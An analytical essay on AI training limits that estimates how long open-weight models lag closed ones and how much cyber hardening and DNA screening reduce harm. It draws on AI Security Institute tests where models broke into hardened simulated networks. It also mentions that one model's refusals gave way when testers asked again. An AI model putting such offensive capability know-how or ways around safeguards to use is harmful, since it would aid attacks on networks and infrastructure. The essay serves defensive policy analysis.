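As computing gets cheaper, a cap in FLOP tends to shift from restricting expensive clusters to restricting cheap ones. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach its cap. If performance per dollar kept doubling every two years, the same money would buy enough computing power six years later to reach the cap in three months. Inspectors would have to look for ever cheaper clusters, and better algorithms would make each forbidden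 run more dangerous. The draft's limits on chip production and research are meant to prevent this, but they also widen control in the way Toner objects to.

The buffer that remains after a violation depends on who holds the weights. If the violator publishes them, only the work defenders have already done can help at first. If a government keeps the model secret, defenders still have time to prepare for terrorists getting it, but that government can use the model as soon as training ends. Toner defines the buffer as the time until a capability is widely available, so it is little help in judging the danger from the first holder.

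Defenders would also have little control over delay, since they can't make a secret developer guard its weights. Forecasting would be less affected. Governments could test lawful models, extrapolate to larger ones, and prepare before they had evidence of any violation. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, they could even study the existing models that exceed it. On this reasoning, a ban that holds for three years before someone breaks it gives defenders three extra years to prepare, and much of its value depends on how they use that time.

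## How long defenders have before the capability spreads

Toner's plan works only if the adaptation buffer is long enough to use. No training limit exists, so nobody can measure the buffer that would follow a violation. The closest available measure is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to seven months.

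### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the best closed models moved clearly ahead of the best open-weight model available that day. The average was four months, compared with the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

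The estimate depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag would be six months. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

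In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. The institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, on 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before.

The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, and the institute gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations. Its tests of models from 2025 had found lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But it warns that open models may not follow the unusually large jump in hacking skill that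 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, using a version of Epoch's index built for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released or announced (2026) | Cybersecurity score |
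|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 165 |

Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

The longer lag in October comes partly from a different way of counting. The UK institute compared release dates, while Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was two months old. By release date, GLM-5.3 came just over five months after GPT-5.4. Defenders want to know how long a new capability takes to become available to everyone, so release dates are closer to what they need.

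Other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Lyptus Research compared models by the length of hacking tasks they can complete, measured in human working time, and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched on a general index, but further behind the best closed model at the time.

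A model's distance from the current frontier is easy to confuse with the time it takes to match a given capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, but it could still be only a few months behind if the frontier is moving fast. A defender preparing for one particular capability needs to know the time lag. The distance to the frontier matters more if a violator already has a frontier model and everyone else has to use weaker ones.

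The lag also depends on the skill. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool at detecting a common type of access-control flaw in a test by the security company Semgrep. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a similar pattern in August, when GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of two leading US models, but trailed both at developing attacks.

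By November the difference had shrunk further in at least one test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download met 73 percent of the objectives, compared with about 81 percent for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

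### How a capability spreads

Four mechanisms account for most of the spread, and a secret violator can block some of them more easily than others.

**Less training compute.** Epoch AI's data clearly show the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 on the general index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about eleven times less, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

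By these estimates, GPT-5 would have broken a training limit of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 would have made much the same capability public within six months without breaking the limit.

**Distillation.** A developer can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is cheaper than starting from scratch. It is unclear how much of the measured catching up comes from distillation. The British and US institutes jointly tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but far behind the leading US models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for this gap. That would make sense if the US models refuse most requests for attack code, because a model trained on their answers would then see little of it.

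Someone who steals the model's weights doesn't have to catch up at all. Stealing the training method helps less, because the thief still needs the chips and time for a training run.

A developer can spread the capability deliberately by publishing the model's weights, and some wait before doing so. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by October anyone could download it. Governments currently have little say in such releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

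Users may not need to remove a published model's safeguards. In the AISI tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

People can also improve a published model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training (further training of an existing model). An agreement that counted only the computation used to train new models would miss such an improvement. MIRI's draft caps further training too, but inspectors would have trouble applying the cap to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

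### Why a secret model's lag may differ

All the measured lags come from a period when competing companies could legally train any model they could afford and study each other's products. Three of these conditions could be different after a violation.

If the violator keeps the model entirely to itself, outsiders can't query it, so they can't distil it and don't know what it can do. They may still learn that it exists, and therefore that the capability is achievable, but they have to work out how to develop it themselves.

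Most potential imitators would be obeying the limit. In 2026, by contrast, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were all free to train successors to the models that had just beaten theirs. If the agreement held everywhere else, a second developer would have to break the rules too, or wait until the capability could be reached within the cap. This could stretch the lag well beyond seven months, though no one has data on how far.

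Measured lags are also counted from a model's release, which may be months after training finished, whereas the lag for a secret model is counted from the end of training. Counting from the earlier date adds time, but some of that time will have passed before anyone outside learns of the model, and a defence that waits for detection can use only the rest.

The lag could also be zero from the start if the limit is as far below the current frontier as MIRI's and the violator exceeds it only slightly.

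### The window in each situation

If a government keeps the model secret, criminals and terrorists may not get it for a long time. The government can prevent distillation and publication, so the model would spread only through theft, a disloyal employee, or a decision to share it with an ally or proxy group. But this delay lasts only while other states keep to the limit. If they respond by resuming their own development, as in Gan's model, the race restarts and the measured lags become relevant again. Defenders have no such delay against the government itself, which can use the model as soon as training ends.

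If a company sells access to the model, four to seven months is a reasonable first guess, because this case is closest to the conditions under which researchers measured the lags. Rivals could start to imitate the model on the day it goes on sale. Selling it also makes a violation easier to notice, because customers can see how good the model is, and the government may then order the company to withdraw it. Withdrawal would stop further distillation, but imitators would keep the answers they had already collected. A company that uses the model only internally is closer to the secret state case.

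After a theft, how long defenders have depends on the thief. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep the model to itself, so the model may spread no further for years. Criminals might sell copies, and an activist might post it online, as someone did with Llama. Outsiders often won't know which kind of thief has the model, so they would be wise to plan for the shortest case.

If the violator publishes the weights, others can get the capability the same day, though a large model may not run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. In the meantime, people can rent computing power, and the price is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and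 $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

### A worked timeline

The following example is invented, but it shows how much depends on the day defenders start. Day 0 is the day a violator finishes training a prohibited model. The other parties detect the violation on day 60, and the capability becomes widely available on day 120, which is about the four-month lag that Epoch measured. Defenders are hardening computer systems, and after t days of work the share they have hardened is

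share = 1 − e^(−t/90)

Each day defenders fix about 1.1 percent of the systems that are still exposed, so progress slows as fewer remain. Half the systems are fixed after 62 days, but fixing 90 percent takes 207 days.

| Work begins | Days of work before day 120 | Share hardened by day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before training ends | 210 | 90% |
| Day 0, under a standing plan | 120 | 74% |
| Day 60, at detection | 60 | 49% |
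| Day 90, a month after detection | 30 | 28% |

Nobody outside knows about the model on day 0, so the defenders in the second row are following a standing plan that doesn't wait for a violation. Compared with starting at detection, this cuts the exposed share from 51 percent to 26 percent, without any improvement in inspection or intelligence. If governments spend a month after detection deciding who is responsible and who pays, as in the last row, the exposed share rises by another 21 percentage points. Starting on day 0 instead of three months earlier raises it by less.

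In this model, only the gap between the start of work and the spread of the capability matters, so delaying the spread by 60 days helps as much as starting 60 days sooner. With a seven-month lag, the capability spreads on day 210 and defenders who start at detection reach 81 percent, more than the standing plan reaches with a four-month lag. Governments can delay the spread only in some situations, but they always control the start date, so most of the useful decisions come before any violation.

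The formula leaves out three things that could change this conclusion. The first holder can attack from day 0, when even the standing plan will have hardened no systems unless work began earlier. The formula also counts all systems equally, though a hospital or a power company matters more than most and may take longer to fix. Finally, it ignores that attackers choose their targets. If 26 percent of systems are exposed, a criminal who can find them may do almost as much damage as before, so the harm avoided could be well below 74 percent.

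Defenders who start before anyone has seen the model have to guess what it can do, so some of their work may be wasted. The systems they harden may not stay secure either, since better models will find new flaws. Papadatos, the head of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Day 120 is also a less abrupt deadline than the example suggests. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out. (On Epoch's index it was still slightly behind.) A wave of critical software flaws followed in late October. Lambert largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that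 an attacker still has to get victims to a malicious website, for example. If harm builds up gradually after a capability spreads, work done after day 120 still has value, and a late start matters less than the table implies.

The 90-day constant is also invented, and a single number can't describe every kind of defence. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of users within days, but a new factory for protective equipment may take years to build. For measures that slow, a response that started at detection would achieve almost nothing by day 120, and a standing plan that began on day 0 would achieve little more.

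## How much cyber hardening reduces harm

The worked timeline treated every hardened system as safe, but a capable attacker will still get into some of them. The amount of harm that hardening averts depends on how often attacks still succeed and how much damage each one does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published some of the most direct evidence on 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that experts had spent five months designing and securing.

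### What hardening consists of

An attacker who wants to shut down a water company, for example, usually starts by finding one machine to break into. The attacker then collects passwords, moves to other machines, and eventually reaches the ones that run the pumps or hold customer records. Hardening puts obstacles at each stage.

Companies can start by taking machines off the open internet. Attackers scan for any system that responds, such as a login page an engineer set up for remote maintenance. If staff can reach the page only through a private connection, attackers have one fewer place to start. This helps even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. A company must first know what it has exposed, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep track of exposed systems and who owns them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened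 cyber range*.

Machines that must stay reachable need patches, updates that fix known flaws. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. The NCSC therefore wants organisations to install patches within hours, not days. Those that can't update everything at once should start with internet-facing systems, then critical security systems, Computer Weekly reports.

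Segmenting a network means dividing it into parts and controlling the traffic between them, so that someone who takes over an office laptop can't directly reach the pump controls. The parts also need separate administrator accounts, because otherwise an attacker can get into all of them with one stolen password.

Some intruders will get through anyway, so someone has to notice them and disconnect the machines they have taken over. Software can flag an unusual login at 3 a.m., but that achieves little if nobody acts on it until morning.

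A company whose files are encrypted or wiped by an attacker can restore them from backups without paying a ransom, provided the attacker can't reach the backups too. Staff need to rehearse restoring them, because a long outage can do more damage than the break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Bernardi and colleagues classify backups as a remedy rather than a defence. Backups don't help with stolen data, since the thief still has it.

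Finally, organisations can retire legacy systems, old products that often no longer receive patches. The NCSC advises replacing or disconnecting any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, the owner should assume an attacker may already be inside it.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that only the urgency of this advice was new.

### Two simulated networks

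The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, is the undefended network with the 32-step attack from the previous section. The designers built in a weakness, and the model starts with a foothold and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

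The AI Security Institute (AISI) made the next range, Zero Energy, much harder. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether models could find their own way through a company network with no deliberately planted route. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says, citing another summary, that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete path to the target.

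The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts and computers, with separate installations for the company's offices, IT management and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run security software.

Each model started on a computer with hacking tools, connected to the network but without a login. AISI told it to obtain the hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator account, and gave no hints about how to do so. In Windows, an attacker can often use such a hash to log in without knowing the password.

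| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

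AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do original security research like this on its ranges, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### What Zero Energy did and did not test

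AISI turned off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse to help with attacks. That matters a lot when judging the danger from OpenAI's customers, but less here, because someone who trains a model in secret need not add any.

The router error is a more serious problem. A misconfiguration let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers directly from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI describes this as unintentionally starting from a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login. The error makes the test less useful as a measure of segmentation. However, AISI's own review missed it, and ordinary companies make such mistakes too.

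Other conditions made the attack easier. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI switched off a group of Windows features because they worked badly inside the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, makes stored login secrets harder to steal. The range also had no software patches from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

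Some conditions may have made the test harder. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old equipment that real companies accumulate, and the models had no internet access. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so it calls them a floor, "not a ceiling".

Very few of the usual hardening measures received a full test:

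| Measure | Its part in Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Removing internet exposure | Not tested, because the models started with access to the network |
| Patching in hours | Not tested, because the patches were months old |
| Segmenting networks | Partly tested, but the router error let the models go around a barrier |
| Detecting and isolating intruders | Automatic protection only, with no staff to respond |
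| Restoring from backups | Not tested, because the goal was only to obtain a password hash |
| Retiring legacy systems | In place from the start, since the network had none |

The results therefore show that a tidy, carefully designed network can't be relied on to keep out the best models of late 2026 if nobody is monitoring it, but they don't show what would have happened with monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours, so a team on duty around the clock would have that long to notice the attack. A company that monitors its network only during office hours could miss the whole attack, because a median run started at 5 p.m. would finish at 8.24 the next morning.

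Haigh similarly said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. AISI plans a new version of the range with stronger isolation, in which models will start from both outside and inside the network. That should give a better idea of how much it helps to keep attackers out of a network.

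### How long the hardening held

GPT-5.6 Sol's results give a rough measure of what the extra security achieved. According to OpenAI, the model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, an undefended network. It failed every attempt on the hardened network, Zero Energy, where it presumably had the same head start as the Astra models.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defences, because the two networks also differ in other ways. The 7 out of 10 is also OpenAI's own figure. On the same range, OpenAI reports 2 successes out of 10 for GPT-5.5, while AISI found 3, though a difference that small could be chance.

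Release dates give a crude measure of how long the protection lasted. A model first finished The Last Ones in April, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could finish Zero Energy. By this measure, five months of work by specialists gained about five months of safety from the best available model. GPT-6.2 Astra then cut the median cost of an attack by about 60 percent within about two more months.

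The protection lasts longer against attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model. Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, so a company that hardened its network to Zero Energy's standard in 2026 might have some months before criminals could run such an attack without a closed model. After that, its defences would depend more on the measures AISI didn't test.

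Suppose a company had used GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer to look for weaknesses in a network like this one. Sol would have found no way in, and neither would the human reviewers, if Diario TI's account is right. The company could easily have concluded that it was secure. Under a training limit, defenders restricted to lawful models would run the same risk against a violator's stronger one. They could still use a weaker model to find and fix many flaws, but a clean result wouldn't prove that they were safe.

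Other targets are harder to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from the company's own challenges, some of which require finding an unknown flaw. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except Elite, the hardest, where neither model solved any challenges. Most challenges rated Medium or Hard also remained unsolved. But Astra found several unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile systems. A company can't patch these flaws until someone reports them to the maker.

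### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws first. OpenAI's restricted-access programme for this, Daybreak, is similar to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI says it gives more permissive tools to verified defenders who accept stricter identity checks, limits on what they may test, and more oversight. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Daybreak was being extended to security firms, which can build the models into products that other organisations already use.

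OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* reports that the company's scanning service has checked more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases since March 2026. People have marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI counts over 500,000 more as fixed based on automatic checks.

These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in the programme looking successful. They also don't measure how much harm the programme has averted. A finding might be a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server, or a minor weakness that nobody would exploit. About seven in eight of the claimed fixes have been checked only automatically. Even a genuine fix protects an organisation only after it has installed the corrected software.

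Another of OpenAI's examples shows that fixes take time even at a well-resourced company. OpenAI's researchers used a Daybreak model to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. An attacker could have combined the flaws to escape one of V8's security barriers. When OpenAI published the example, Google had fixed one flaw and the other was still going through confidential disclosure.

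Reports from outside the AI companies are more cautious. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which a British government team used frontier models to scan the government's public code. The team warns that a model that scores well on benchmarks won't necessarily help find and fix real vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital's review, discussed earlier, also found a gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them in the months after Mythos appeared.

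Finding flaws can even make things worse for a while, because every organisation has to install the fixes. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI quickly uncovers many hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. A hospital with two IT staff will struggle to keep up, however good the patches are.

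Attackers have so far used only a small fraction of the flaws that people find. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that, by the NCSC's figures, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received an official identifier in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities gained about 400. Around 40 of those were zero-days, meaning that no fix existed when attackers first used them.

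By this count, attackers exploited roughly one vulnerability for every hundred reported, and in about nine cases out of ten the flaw was already public when exploitation began. An organisation that patched the right 1 percent quickly enough could therefore have avoided most of the attacks in the catalogue. However, the catalogue contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and quiet attacks through unknown flaws are the most likely to be missing. Irregular's findings also suggest that strong models could make zero-days more common, so a violator with the best model in the world might not need to wait for anyone to publish a flaw.

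The NCSC notes that scanning with AI can leak sensitive information or give models too much access to live systems, and it recommends that both people and AI check the results.

### The race to install a patch

Attackers don't need a zero-day if their victims patch slowly. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it still disrupted hospitals across Britain.

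According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, the NCSC found that attackers already need only days to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack, and AI could reduce this to hours. Suppose attackers start work when a patch comes out. An organisation is then exposed from the moment their attack works until it installs the patch. Using invented but plausible times:

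| Time taken to install the patch | Exposed if attackers need 5 days | Exposed if attackers need 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 days | 29 days 18 hours |
| 3 days | Not exposed | 2 days 18 hours |
| 12 hours | Not exposed | 6 hours |

Faster attackers make little difference to an organisation that takes a month to patch, because it was already exposed for most of that time. They make the most difference to organisations that patch in a few days. In this example, patching in three days used to be fast enough, but now it leaves almost three days in which anyone with the attack can get in. This is why the NCSC asks organisations to patch within hours, starting with internet-facing systems.

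Organisations can't always meet that standard, because a patch can break other software and careful operators test it before installing it. Even at 12 hours, the organisation in the example is exposed for six. During that time it depends on the attacker not reaching the machine, or on someone noticing the intrusion. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, tells network defenders in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026) that effective security controls remain their best defence against AI-discovered vulnerabilities, and that they also need ways to detect and contain malicious activity.

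Patches fix flaws that defenders know about. Isolation and backups also help against unknown flaws, so they lose less of their value when an attacker has a prohibited model that is better than the defenders' models.

### Water and power

Water and power companies find most of this harder than office-based businesses do. They can't easily interrupt their systems for updates, and many have few security staff and small budgets. Even a failed attack can cause damage, because industrial equipment may malfunction when it receives unexpected commands.

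*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests of how well AI can plan attacks on such systems, published by the security company Frenos in October 2026. Researchers gave 10 models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps needed to achieve a specific objective. The study included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

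Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts, but the results don't follow the usual ranking of models. Three others that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent, less than the best foreign open-weight model at 36.2 percent. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent. Some leading models may have scored lower because they refused requests that others accepted, but the figures alone can't confirm this.

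Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check its results, and a security company benefits when its customers are worried. It also tested only planning. To cause a blackout, an attacker with a good plan must still get into the network, stay there unnoticed and send commands that have the intended physical effect. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a more capable one could have improved the models' performance.

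The open-weight result shows that a model anyone can download already produces a workable plan about a third of the time. This suggests that the adaptation buffer for this step has partly run out, whether or not anyone breaks a training limit. The difficulty of carrying out the plan still protects utilities, and hardening can add to that difficulty. Thomas notes that once attackers are inside, AI could map an industrial network without the time constraints of a human hacker. That makes it more important to keep control systems off the internet and separate from office networks, which utilities can often do without changing the machinery itself. The White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to help operators with the costs.

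### A thousand utilities

Suppose a country has 1,000 water and power utilities and an attacker with a prohibited model tries to break into all of them. If each attempt cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the campaign would cost about $168,000. Without extra hardening, each utility has a 20 percent chance of being compromised.

That 20 percent could come from two stages. The attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting into the office network, and from there a 40 percent chance of reaching the control systems, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The utilities might halve the first figure by taking machines off the internet and patching faster, and might halve the second with better segmentation. The chance of compromise would then be 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percent, so two measures that each only halve one figure would together cut the risk to a quarter.

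If hardening cuts each of 1,000 utilities' independent risk of a breach from 20 percent to 5 percent, the expected number of breaches falls from 200 to 50. But at least one breach remains almost certain, because the chance that no utility is breached is 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23. To bring the chance of any breach down to 50 percent, each utility would have to cut its own risk to about 0.07 percent, roughly a seventieth of the hardened figure.

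This is the one-success premise from the case for enforcement, and its force again depends on how much harm a single breach does. If each compromised utility leaves one town without running water for a week, sparing 150 towns is a great improvement. If one breach could bring down the whole national grid, preventing three out of four might avert very little harm.

Hardening also shortens the wait for repairs, because there are fewer breaches to fix. Suppose the country has 20 emergency teams, each team takes a week to restore one utility, and all the breaches happen at once. With 200 breaches, the last utility recovers after ten weeks, and the utilities lose a total of 1,100 weeks of service. With 50 breaches, the last one recovers after three weeks, and the total is 90 weeks. Hardening that cuts breaches by 75 percent therefore cuts lost service by about 92 percent.

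All these figures assume that the utilities fail independently, but they may not. Models that could defeat one of Zero Energy's defences generally went on to defeat the rest, and utilities may also share products. If all 1,000 utilities use the same remote-access software, and the attacker's model has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw in it that opens every network, the expected number of breaches is still 50, but the actual number would be either 0 or 1,000. If all 1,000 were breached, the last utility would wait 50 weeks for repairs. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss would be 1,275 utility-weeks, which is more than the utilities would lose from 200 separate breaches with no hardening. A government preparing the sector therefore needs to know which products its utilities share, as well as how secure each one is.

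## How much biosecurity measures reduce harm

The premise that an attacker needs to succeed only once is more worrying in biology than in computer security, because a single infection can grow into an epidemic, while a breach at one water company harms that company's customers. But an outbreak takes time to grow, and defenders can act at several points. They can make dangerous genetic material harder to buy, detect the outbreak while it is small, slow it with masks and cleaner air, and protect people with vaccines and drugs.

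### What AI adds to the threat

Few people have the skills to work with dangerous pathogens, and the worry is that AI could give others some of those skills. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it. Novices helped by AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent.

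Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus.

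Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, the trial's primary endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant. The data are about as compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters as with AI multiplying them by 2.6. With only nine successes in total, the trial could hardly have settled whether AI helps novices finish the tasks.

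Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, though the pooled interval includes no benefit.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and attributes part of the failure to bad advice, which the models had often given. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the real barrier. On one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have planned correctly and 12 of them finished, a success rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so up to 41 percent of those with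 a sound plan succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that later trials could find a larger effect.

For newer models, the public evidence is mostly what developers write in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic judges that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but says it is uncertain.

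The most worrying assessment is in *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic again concluded that the models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This assessment is the closest available guide to a prohibited model of similar ability, which might also lack safeguards. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and a trial like Hong's with a 2026 model would be much better evidence.

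### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Some laboratories make DNA on site with benchtop synthesisers, which can have the same checks built in.

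Nobody can count the attacks that DNA synthesis screening has prevented, so the evidence of its effect is indirect. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses for Britain and the EU in which the benefits can outweigh the costs to providers and researchers, but any such result depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Coverage is easier to measure. Of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide, only 69 have screening that outsiders can identify. This figure understates coverage, because some firms may screen without saying so and the count gives small and large firms equal weight. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that major providers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent.

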